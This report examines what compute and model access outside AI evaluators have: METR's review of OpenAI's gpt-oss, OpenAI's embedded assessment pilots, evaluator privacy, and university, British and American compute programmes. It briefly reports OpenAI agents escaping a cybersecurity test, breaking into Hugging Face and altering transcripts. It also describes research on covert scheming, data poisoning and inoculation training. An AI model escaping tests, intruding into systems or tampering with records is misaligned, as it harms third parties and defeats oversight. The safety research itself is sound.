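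According to METR, the reviewers first received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts came from an earlier trial of the method on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, rather than on gpt-oss. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a session that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says lasted one hour. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out requests for a much longer training programme.

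METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, so METR thought ProtocolQA could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High risk.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated scores and reran all the models on it. It added training examples more like the test, made by having o3 insert errors into protocols. It also reported how much of the improvement came from removing refusals and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of METR's 17, though METR's own table shows 8 rather than 9.

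OpenAI didn't give METR its criteria for a High rating. It first called its decision holistic. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. So METR could judge whether the training was thorough, but not how close the result came to the thresholds. The review also didn't cover whether releasing the weights was wise, or what a better-funded group could do with them.

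METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the final one, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

A review like this takes outsiders almost no compute. This one improved the experiment, but a review can't replace an independent run, which outsiders couldn't have done if gpt-oss had stayed closed.

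### Fine-tuning services and embedded evaluators

Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then query that copy. Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure as an example. METR used such a service for its 2024 work on GPT-4.

These services, like Fireworks' service for open models, don't suit interpretability. The developer also chooses which models and training methods to offer. If it rejects hazardous training examples, evaluators can't use the service for the tests that matter most, so AL2 specifies "unfiltered" fine-tuning. Evaluators also can't tell from a price per token how many GPU-hours a run took, which makes it hard to compare the result with an adversary's budget.

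Deeper access became a public issue after July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations would have been a valuable second source, but Henry found no mention of them in METR's 91-page report.

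In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work in a secure environment on the company's premises.

| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during training, rollouts and monitoring records |
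| Apollo Research | Test whether models work covertly against their developer | Selected models and training data, with tools and compute |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their raw reasoning |

Goodfire's project is the clearest 2026 case of an outside organisation reading the activations of a closed frontier model. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, so Goodfire is not a fully independent judge of OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, also backs Goodfire.

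No comparable case of fine-tuning is publicly known. METR's plan includes "elicitation experiments", which could involve further training, but the access OpenAI lists for it covers sampling from the model and reading records. For now, only the developer's staff can do all three jobs on a closed model. For example, Anthropic's researchers read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 in their own audit before its release, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

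In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. One complaint was that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who sets the budget

Working on the developer's hardware removes most of the obstacles described in earlier sections. The developer already has the memory, well-tuned software and engineers who know the model. It can also easily supply the compute, since the 74,000-hour project would use less than 2% of what it took to pre-train Kimi K2.

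However, the developer then controls how much testing happens. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for compute and supplies the devices, but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. It approves the people who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

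An evaluator's training run may still be improving when its GPU-hours run out. The evaluator can look for more money to continue if the model is open, but on the developer's machines it has to ask the developer for more time, even though the result might embarrass the developer. A developer acting in good faith could still refuse, because it always has other uses for the chips, and ending the run early would bias the findings.

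Agreeing on a number of GPU-hours before any results come in, with a reserve for failed runs, would reduce this problem. Transluce plans instead to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then tell a test that found nothing from one that stopped early, although the missing experiment would still not have been run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its evaluation publicly. Apollo was already using that right by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for a definite answer.

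### What each side wants to keep private

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues say that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its hidden size, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help someone carry out a real attack. An evaluator that works with several companies might also carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach", given safeguards such as temporary accounts, activity logs and nondisclosure agreements. Other industries routinely use such safeguards, though thieves may try harder to steal a leading AI model than to steal most of the secrets auditors handle.

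Evaluators also need to keep their tests confidential. If test questions reach the developer, they may end up in training data and make later scores unreliable. A developer that knows what a test measures can also improve the score without making the model safer. Some tests contain hazardous information. When evaluators use an interface the developer runs, the developer can in principle see everything they do. The Code forbids signatories to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, but evaluators cannot easily check whether a developer complies.

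Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem formally. Let *P* be what each side wants to hide from the other, and *R* what each side needs to know about the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

*P*developer ∩ *R*evaluator ≠ ∅ and *P*evaluator ∩ *R*developer ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need activations that the developer wants to protect. The developer may also want proof that the evaluator is running only the agreed tests, which could mean monitoring the evaluator's work.

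Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible solutions. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each needs, if developers agreed to give up some control. Cryptography could be used to prove facts about a test without revealing the test, but they knew of no work on proving that a developer isn't logging queries. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, have worked in a small demonstration, but it only ran a benchmark and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

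The intermediary, a neutral facility, is the most practical of these for compute-heavy work, because cryptographic methods and enclaves are still too inefficient for very large computations. But it would need about 200 H100s to allow full fine-tuning of a closed model the size of Kimi K2.

Some people would prefer evaluators to have less privacy, because public tests are easier to criticise and developers can help if they know what an evaluator is trying to do. After one early audit, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the evaluators' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits while keeping them independent.

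The amount of data that has to leave the developer's servers also depends on the job. The probe in the earlier example needs only 72 MB of averaged activations from Kimi K2, which a developer could check and release. Training a standard dictionary on one layer uses 115 TB of activations, more than 50 times the size of the model's weights. The Code recommends limiting output rates to prevent theft of the weights, and a limit strict enough to protect the 2 TB of weights would also stop an evaluator from exporting 115 TB of activations. The evaluator would have to train the dictionary on the developer's chips and export only the finished 30 GB file, if the developer agreed to release it.

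## What universities and independent evaluators have

Evaluators who work outside a developer's premises need to own, share or rent chips. A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, which together have about half the memory that Kimi K2's 4-bit weights need. Several universities own enough GPUs to train every parameter of the model, but doing so would take up much of a university's cluster.

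### What one researcher can use

The most direct figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. It asked what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned. Most respondents had between one and eight GPUs. The typical respondent could use four for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth.

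Four A100s running for a week provide 672 GPU-hours, or about 220 H100-hours if an A100 is a third as fast as an H100. That is eight times the compute needed to fine-tune Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens. However, four A100s don't have enough memory to hold the model's weights, even at 4-bit precision, and eight would have little memory left for anything else. Most of the researchers in the survey therefore had enough compute for a small fine-tuning job on Kimi K2, but not enough memory.

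Later studies count the GPUs that researchers used, which may be fewer than they could have used. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Only about one paper in six gave a number of GPUs. The median was four, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the author's survey answer. Authors reported using more GPUs than the paper listed in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%, so counts based on papers tend to be too low.

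*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 2025, using 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two and 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's largest set-up had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion FLOPs per second, equal to that of four A100s. This was nearly 14 times the 2020 median, mainly because researchers had newer chips and somewhat more of them. Papers with industry authors reported larger set-ups, so the median for purely academic work is probably lower.

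Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) also gives one to eight GPUs as typical, though its figure may come from the same 2024 survey. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), from this November, still cites a 2024 survey for its typical figure of four GPUs. The best estimate of what academics can use is therefore more than two years old, and many academics may have better chips by now. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the H100 and H200 in AI papers will more than double this year to 9,823. The older A100 still leads with 15,327 mentions, and the RTX 4090, a desktop card, has 6,557.

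GPU access varies widely between researchers, which averages don't show. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of its participants, who came from both academia and industry, had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen participants (6.6%) had access to 86% of all the GPUs reported. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster, only four desktop GPUs in one computer.

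### Campus clusters

Many universities also run campus-wide clusters. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, examined more than 50 leading institutions, counting systems with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion FLOPs per second and excluding temporary cloud credits. They estimate that university systems have grown by about 18% a year, compared with 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry.

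At those rates, university capacity doubles in just over four years, national laboratory capacity in about two, and industrial capacity in 14 months. After five years, industry's lead over universities would be nearly eight times its starting size. These rates are only a rough guide to AI capacity, because many of the speeds Shu and colleagues quote come from a standard supercomputer test of 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit. The survey covers the best-equipped universities, so it shows little about the rest.

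Computing departments with less research funding may be falling further behind. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of 57 US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed nearly flat.

Harvard, the University of Texas at Austin and Princeton have bought H100s, according to Stanford HAI. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024) says Princeton reserved its chips for larger projects in its language-model initiative. Shu and colleagues report a $45 million system at Texas A&M with 760 GPUs from the Hopper family, which includes the H100. Stanford University lists 248 H100s in its Marlowe cluster. Empire AI, a coalition of New York universities including Columbia, Cornell and NYU, started with 96 H100s and planned to expand, according to Kantrowitz's *Universities,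 Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*.

The table compares these clusters with the 200 H100s needed to fully fine-tune Kimi K2. Most of the numbers date from 2023 to 2025, so some clusters may be larger now.

| Cluster | GPUs | Status of the figure | Share needed to fine-tune all of Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M | 760 Hopper | Planned in 2025 | 26% |
| UT Austin | 600 H100s | Purchase announced in 2024 | 33% |
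| Harvard | 384 H100s | Purchase announced in 2023 | 52% |
| Princeton | 300 H100s | In place in 2024 | 67% |
| Stanford (Marlowe) | 248 H100s | In use | 81% |
| Empire AI | 96 H100s | First phase, 2024 | Too small without offloading |

Only the two largest are big enough for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3, which takes at least 560 H100s. By comparison, Colossus 1, a single cluster owned by the AI developer xAI, has 200,000 GPUs, according to Air Street Press.

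Clusters outside the United States can be harder to use for very large models when each node has few GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions rely mainly on A100s and increasingly put four in each node. Even with 80 GB per chip, an evaluator would need two such nodes to load the 4-bit Kimi K2. The institutions had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users.

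### Owning many GPUs and using many at once

A university can own hundreds of GPUs while each of its researchers can use only a few. Stanford's Marlowe has 248 H100s, which provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. NVIDIA's *Stanford's DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* reports more than 500 active research accounts. If the accounts shared the machine equally, each would get at most about 4,300 GPU-hours a year, or about half a GPU running continuously.

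Full fine-tuning of Kimi K2 would need 25 of Marlowe's 31 nodes at once, leaving six for everyone else. A single day would use 4,800 GPU-hours, more than an average account's share for the year. Stanford doesn't have to divide the time equally, and a cluster's managers can set aside time for large jobs, but someone would have to decide that one evaluation is worth delaying hundreds of other projects.

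Large jobs also tend to wait longer to start. When a job needs 25 nodes, the scheduling software has to keep nodes idle as they become free until it has all 25, or let smaller jobs go first. Some of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents already waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines, although most of them wanted only a few.

The nodes also need a fast network between them, and 41% of respondents said their cluster did not support jobs on more than one node. One respondent complained that without a fast network it was hard to fit models with more than 7 billion parameters. A university with 25 nodes but no fast network between them has enough total memory for full fine-tuning of Kimi K2 but can't combine it. It could still use the nodes for smaller jobs, such as running 25 separate tests of a model that fits on one node.

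A third difference is how long one user can hold the chips. The reinforcement learning example, at 5,600 H100-hours, would take more than a week on 32 H100s, and many clusters don't let one user hold that many for that long.

Announced purchases are an even weaker guide to what researchers can use. Air Street Press tracks orders for Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, which include the GB200 and GB300, and found that less than 5% of the GPUs ordered were in operation by July 2026. Most of those orders come from companies and governments, but a university's new cluster also needs power, cooling and a network before anyone can use it, and then it needs staff. At Stanford, a team of research data scientists helps faculty spread their training across nodes. A small evaluator would have to do that work itself.

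### What renting costs

Evaluators can avoid the queue by renting GPUs. At the 2026 prices used in earlier examples, $2 and $3.85 per H100-hour, 200 H100s cost between $9,600 and $18,500 a day.

Renting by the hour lets an evaluator use many chips briefly. At $2 per hour, 5,600 H100-hours cost about $11,200, whether the evaluator rents eight chips for 29 days or 256 chips for 22 hours. Renting 256 chips this way requires a provider that has that many connected chips free and will rent them for less than a day. Providers often want longer commitments for large clusters, so a short job can cost well above the hourly price multiplied by the hours used.

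Buying a machine costs less than renting one if it is always in use. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from Amazon's cloud service for five years. The reservation works out to $1.85 per A100-hour, compared with less than $0.60 for the purchased machine if it runs constantly for five years, before electricity and staff.

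Whole clusters cost more per chip. The price of the Texas A&M system works out to about $59,000 per GPU, or $1.35 per GPU-hour over five years of constant use. If the chips were busy only two-thirds of the time, each useful hour would cost about $2, the same as renting. Universities can keep a cluster busy because they have many users. An evaluator that needs hundreds of chips for a few weeks before a model's release, and very few for the rest of the year, would usually spend less by renting. But most academics in the 2024 survey had no cash to rent chips.

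### Independent evaluators

Epoch AI is a non-profit that tests AI models and studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant for compute from Coefficient Giving, dated July 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, the grant would buy 300,000 hours, equivalent to running about 34 H100s for a year. That is enough for about four research projects like the 74,000-hour example on Kimi K2. The grant will buy fewer GPU-hours if Epoch spends part of it on API fees for closed models.

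Epoch could also spend more than the grant on compute, because Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support.

Developers can also donate compute to evaluators, as OpenAI does in its pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research. An evaluator's cash budget doesn't include this compute, so it understates the work the evaluator can do on that developer's models. Donated time on OpenAI's machines doesn't help an evaluator study another developer's model, such as Kimi K3.

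The costs of published experiments also give a rough indication of evaluators' resources. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. The AISI-led study of token budgets would have cost about $141,000 at the Kimi K2.6 prices used earlier if every attempt had used its full limit. The actual bill could be higher because the study used more expensive closed models, or lower because most attempts stopped early. Both cases show that evaluators can pay for large numbers of API calls, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the same groups could get 200 connected GPUs. One project's cost also doesn't reveal an organisation's annual budget.

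Developers spend far more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $600,000 every six minutes.

### Nvidia's commitment to British researchers

The largest recent commitment to AI safety researchers came from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised $250 million of computing over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of it will go to the wider research community. The rest will go to Imperial College London and two laboratories: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

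Nvidia is giving researchers computing time that it values at $50 million, not cash. At $2 per hour, $50 million buys 25 million H100-hours, equal to about 2,850 H100s running all year. That is enough for more than 300 projects of 74,000 hours each, or to pre-train Kimi K2 six times. At $3.85 per hour, it buys 13 million hours, or about 1,480 H100s. If Nvidia's valuation uses list prices well above what customers normally pay, researchers will get fewer hours than these estimates.

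When Nvidia made the announcement, it had not settled the commercial terms or the technical design, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). Nvidia plans to provide the computing through cloud companies with data centres in Britain, but it had not chosen them and gave no amounts for the individual laboratories. A week later, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026).

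The planned research covers subjects that matter to outside evaluators, including the safety of open models and repeatable ways to test agents. It also includes work with Nvidia's security products, OpenShell and Sentry. Researchers who use the donated time to evaluate those products would depend on the company they are judging, much as evaluators who use a developer's hardware do.

How the chips are networked will determine which experiments are possible. If the cloud companies offer a few hundred H100s on one fast network, a British group could fine-tune every parameter of Kimi K2. If they provide the same number of GPU hours on separate eight-chip nodes, researchers could still run LoRA on the 4-bit model, train probes and repeat agent tests thousands of times, but they could not fine-tune every parameter, however many hours remained.

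## Public compute programmes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

Governments also pay for supercomputers and give researchers time on them. A successful applicant gets an allocation, which is a fixed number of GPU-hours to use within a set period, and usually no money. In 2026 the largest allocation open to British researchers was 1.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is worth $2.8 million, more than four times Epoch AI's compute grant. But governments set up most of these programmes for science in general, and their rules on subject, timing and openness can be a bigger obstacle for an evaluator than the limit on hours.

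### How large the NAIRR pilot is

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched a pilot in January 2024. It offers time on federally funded machines and services donated by companies.

The most detailed estimate of the pilot's size comes from its first months. CSET added up the six resources on offer in April 2024 and got 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. That implies 754 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, close to the peak of a slower version of the H100. At the standard version's 989 trillion, the total is about 3,800 H100s.

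CSET also counted 3.3 million hours awarded to AI projects. Some were hours on a single GPU and others were hours on a whole node, so the total doesn't convert directly to H100-hours. For the 2.55 million hours tied to a specific machine, CSET calculated 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at peak speed. That equals about 900,000 H100-hours, less than a quarter of what it takes to pre-train Kimi K2.

Both figures are out of date. One machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the capacity, and CSET noted that it was due to close in October 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the machines on offer in January 2026, which include the other five resources in CSET's estimate but no longer include Summit. Those five provide less than 0.5 exaFLOPS in total, equivalent to fewer than 500 H100s.

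Newer machines have made up for part of the loss.

| Machine | Operator | H100-class GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

These chips have a combined peak of about 1.35 exaFLOPS, just over a third of CSET's 2024 total. The roughly 900 A100s on Dahan's list add the equivalent of about 300 H100s. For work on very large models, the change is better than the totals indicate, because Summit's GPUs were two generations older than the H100 and most had only 16 GB of memory.

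If all 1,360 chips ran all year, they would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours. NAIRR projects get less than that because NSF also allocates time on some of the same machines through an older programme called ACCESS. Only Vista and DeltaAI have enough GPUs to train every parameter of Kimi K2.

### Getting an American allocation

To use NAIRR, a researcher must work for an eligible organisation in the United States on a project that involves AI. Universities and non-profits qualify, and companies sometimes do. Most resources have no citizenship requirement. Researchers must use their compute time within 12 months.

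The pilot has no standard allocation. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, in which they calculate the GPU-hours and storage they need. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and it can reduce the amount requested or offer a different machine. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks.

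*NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. Splitting a full year on the 1,360 H100-class chips equally among 800 projects would have given each about 15,000 GPU-hours. This is only a rough guide to the typical allocation, because the projects ran at different times and many used other hardware.

For smaller needs, NAIRR offers start-up projects, which last up to three months on one machine and are decided within two weeks. Dahan recommends using them to measure how much compute a larger project would take, since reviewers expect applicants to show experience at a similar scale. This is hard for evaluators who have never had a cluster, and a start-up project lets them gain that experience.

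NAIRR's subject priorities suit outside evaluators well. One focus area is improving the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and Dahan lists testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" among suitable projects.

Companies' donations are less dependable than the public machines. In January 2026, Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park and IBM were offering cloud computing through the pilot, but Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies offering access to models, which could support many test runs.

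### New American capacity

NSF is turning the pilot into a permanent service. In September 2026 it announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Jamison, the centre will oversee the resource providers, run the application website and train users. Its announced duties are mainly coordination and support, so any new GPUs will have to come from other programmes.

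One possible source of compute is the $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs that NSF announced in August. The hubs will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and charities to expand access to computing. At $2 per hour, $100 million would buy 50 million H100-hours, but the programme also covers data and workforce training. Its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which may not include testing AI models.

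Georgia Tech opened Nexus, a new machine funded with $20 million from NSF, to researchers nationwide in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90% of its capacity will go to these researchers through ACCESS, and it will also contribute to NAIRR. At the price per GPU that Texas A&M paid for its cluster, $20 million would buy about 340 GPUs, but part of the money probably went on other hardware because Nexus also handles conventional scientific computing.

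The Department of Energy has its own computing centres, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. Dahan lists them as alternatives to NAIRR and warns that eligibility for government machines can depend on the applicant's field or on existing funding from the same agency. Evaluators who study language models may find it harder to qualify than physicists or climate scientists.

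### Isambard-AI and Zenith

Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), has far more capacity in one place. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). A GH200 combines an Arm processor with an H100-class GPU, so one GH200-hour counts here as one H100-hour. Running continuously for a year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours, four times as many as the H100-class chips on the NAIRR list.

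McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put Isambard-AI's speed at over 21 exaFLOPS, but that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and appears to assume that the chips can skip half the weights. The ordinary 16-bit peak is a quarter as high, at about 5.4 exaFLOPS, which is still 1.4 times CSET's total for the NAIRR pilot when it included Summit.

The second machine is Zenith, the AMD system at the University of Cambridge. It replaced Dawn, which had about 1,024 Intel chips, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* calls the new machine Britain's largest AI-for-science platform but does not give its chip count. The ministerial answer also confirms that Isambard-AI did not grow between July 2025 and April 2026.

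The government has promised to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. Narayan puts spending on public computing at up to £2 billion, which also covers a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder) also lists up to £250 million for cloud computing.

### British access routes

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three ways to get time on the Bristol machine. The last column of the table shows how many chips each allocation would keep running continuously for its whole term.

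| Route | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Who can apply | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | 5 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | UK small and medium businesses | 9 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | UK organisations working in priority areas | 6 to 320 |

A Gateway allocation is therefore equivalent to about five GPUs for three months, little more than the four a typical academic can already use. But the allocation is on a machine with thousands of connected chips, so a team could in principle use 200 of them for 50 hours.

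Under the Gateway route described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* (updated October 2026), staff briefly review each application and make awards every two weeks. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. When there isn't enough computing time for all the good applications, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and favours people who have not used AIRR before. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more, which would bring its total to 15,000 hours.

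According to UKRI, Rapid Access is for businesses developing AI products that are not yet on the market. A start-up that builds testing software might qualify, but a university group would not.

The largest allocations come through AI Open Access, which has fixed deadlines. The 2026 call closed on 17 July, and its earliest start date was 24 August. *AI open access call* sets aside up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. This would be enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum size. An earlier call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offered between 200,000 and 1 million hours over six months, so the 2026 call is open to smaller projects.

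Each applicant to AI Open Access must review up to five other proposals, and those who don't do so on time are automatically rejected. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers and gives priority to the top one, using a partial lottery where necessary. Applicants must also show that they have used GPUs before and that a shortage of compute is what limits their research, according to *AI open access call* (2026).

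Some offers have been open only briefly. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector groups one week to propose short projects on Isambard-AI, with priorities that included fundamental AI research and national security. *Cloud access call* (2026), which has also closed, offered small and medium businesses up to £400,000 each in commercial cloud computing.

### Demand for the British machines

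The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users in the first year and says that every call for access was oversubscribed. If those users shared the machine equally, each would get about 12,000 GPU-hours a year, nearly three times an equal share of Stanford's Marlowe cluster.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports the November findings of a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 British universities had run 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Dawn, and there was enough capacity to meet demand during the period studied. London Economics added that demand was already starting to look constrained, partly because the government had begun giving computing time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund.

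Both accounts may be right. Each call has its own budget of hours, so applicants to one call can be rejected while other parts of the machine are idle. The evaluation also covers the early period, when many groups were still preparing their first jobs. Since then, the number of users and access schemes has grown while the number of chips at Bristol hasn't changed, so waiting times are more likely to lengthen than shorten until new machines arrive.

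Salmon also reports on a companion forecast by the consultancy Technopolis, in which British demand is already 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and national programmes meet about 15% of it. Those figures are not consistent with the machines that exist, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply running continuously. The forecast is therefore no basis for planning unless the error is only in the units.

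### The European AI Factories

The European Union is expanding its shared supercomputers, known as EuroHPC, into AI Factories. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) describes a plan to add up to 25,000 H100-equivalents for start-ups, small businesses, researchers and the public sector. That would be four to five times the size of Isambard-AI. The European Commission has also proposed AI Gigafactories, with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, to train and run very large models.

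Both numbers are planned figures. European evaluators would probably get more from the AI Factories than from the Gigafactories, because researchers are among the intended users and most of their jobs need hundreds of chips at most.

### Safety research on Isambard-AI

The clearest examples of AI safety research on a public supercomputer come from Isambard-AI, and AISI took part in all of them. The designers planned for this use, and *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) says the machine must support AISI's mission as well as academic research.

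AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training text. They found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than they had expected. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), acknowledges computing time on Isambard-AI and Baskerville, a smaller British machine.

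A second AISI project examined how descriptions of AI in a model's training data affect its later behaviour. The University of Bristol does not name the paper, but it appears to be *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* reports training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 256 GH200s. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the paper's price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. One model would use up two Gateway allocations, and training four for comparison would take about 80,000 GPU-hours.

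The GPUs in that project averaged 449 trillion FLOPs per second, more than twice the standard assumption for Kimi K2. The model was small enough to fit on one GPU, so the researchers could put a full copy on each and avoid most of the communication that slows down a trillion-parameter model. The result is therefore a poor guide to training Kimi K2, though it is a good one for training small models on GH200s.

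The project closest to frontier scale, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to contain bad behaviour. The researchers first trained models on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in one specially labelled context but not elsewhere. They then trained the models to give dangerous advice in that context and tested them outside it. Most of the team works at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, and AISI gave the team access to Isambard-AI.

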